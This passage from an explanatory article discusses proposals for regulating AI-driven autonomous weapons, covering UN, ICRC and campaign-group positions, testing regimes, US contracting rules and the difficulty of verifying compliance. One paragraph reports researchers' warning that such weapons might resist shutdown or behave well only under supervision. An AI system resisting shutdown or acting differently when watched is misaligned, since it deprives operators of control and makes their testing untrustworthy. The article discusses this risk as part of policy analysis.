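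Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. For now, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons but has no specific rule on testing or retraining a model.

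### Proposed rules for learning weapons

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A ban on targeting people would remove some of the hardest recognition problems, such as telling a farmer with a spade from a soldier, but it would not protect the driver of a farm lorry that a weapon mistakes for an army one.

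"Unpredictable" is harder to apply, because a model can be predictable in forests and unpredictable in cities. States could make the term testable by prohibiting a weapon's use in any type of environment where nobody has measured its error rate. An army that has no local data at the start of a war could still use drones whose operators choose the targets until it has some.

Cummings opposes outright bans, partly because AI has many civilian uses, and prefers strict testing with protocols that countries develop together. Those civilian uses are a good reason not to ban image recognition, but a weaker reason not to ban a particular use of it in weapons. Lasers also have many civilian uses, and states still agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people.

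Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that any fixed treaty could keep up with the technology. They propose a voluntary consortium in which states would agree on tests, including minimum performance when conditions change, and revise them as they discover new failures. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. But a state could stay out, or join and report whatever it likes. A treaty that the main military powers refuse to sign would have a similar problem. States could also combine the two, with a treaty that makes testing compulsory and a standing body that keeps the tests up to date.

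Colijn and Podar think that the Geneva drafts rely too heavily on testing. They are right that models degrade as a war goes on, which is a reason to repeat tests and set expiry dates on approvals. They also warn that weapons might resist shutdown or behave well only under supervision. These dangers could matter for more capable systems, but they have little to do with the small image detectors in most of today's drones, which label objects and make no plans. The draft that Colijn and Podar criticise dates from 2024, before the experts agreed on the latest elements.

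In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that companies document a model's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before they can win a contract. This documentation would be out of date after the first update, so the rule would need to cover every later release too. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told Congress in September that policymakers should consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is.

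Checking compliance would be difficult under any of these proposals. A software update can turn a drone that follows a target picked by an operator into one that picks its own, without changing how the drone looks to an inspector. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. But a one-way attack drone without a data link can't transmit its records, so they may be destroyed when it explodes.
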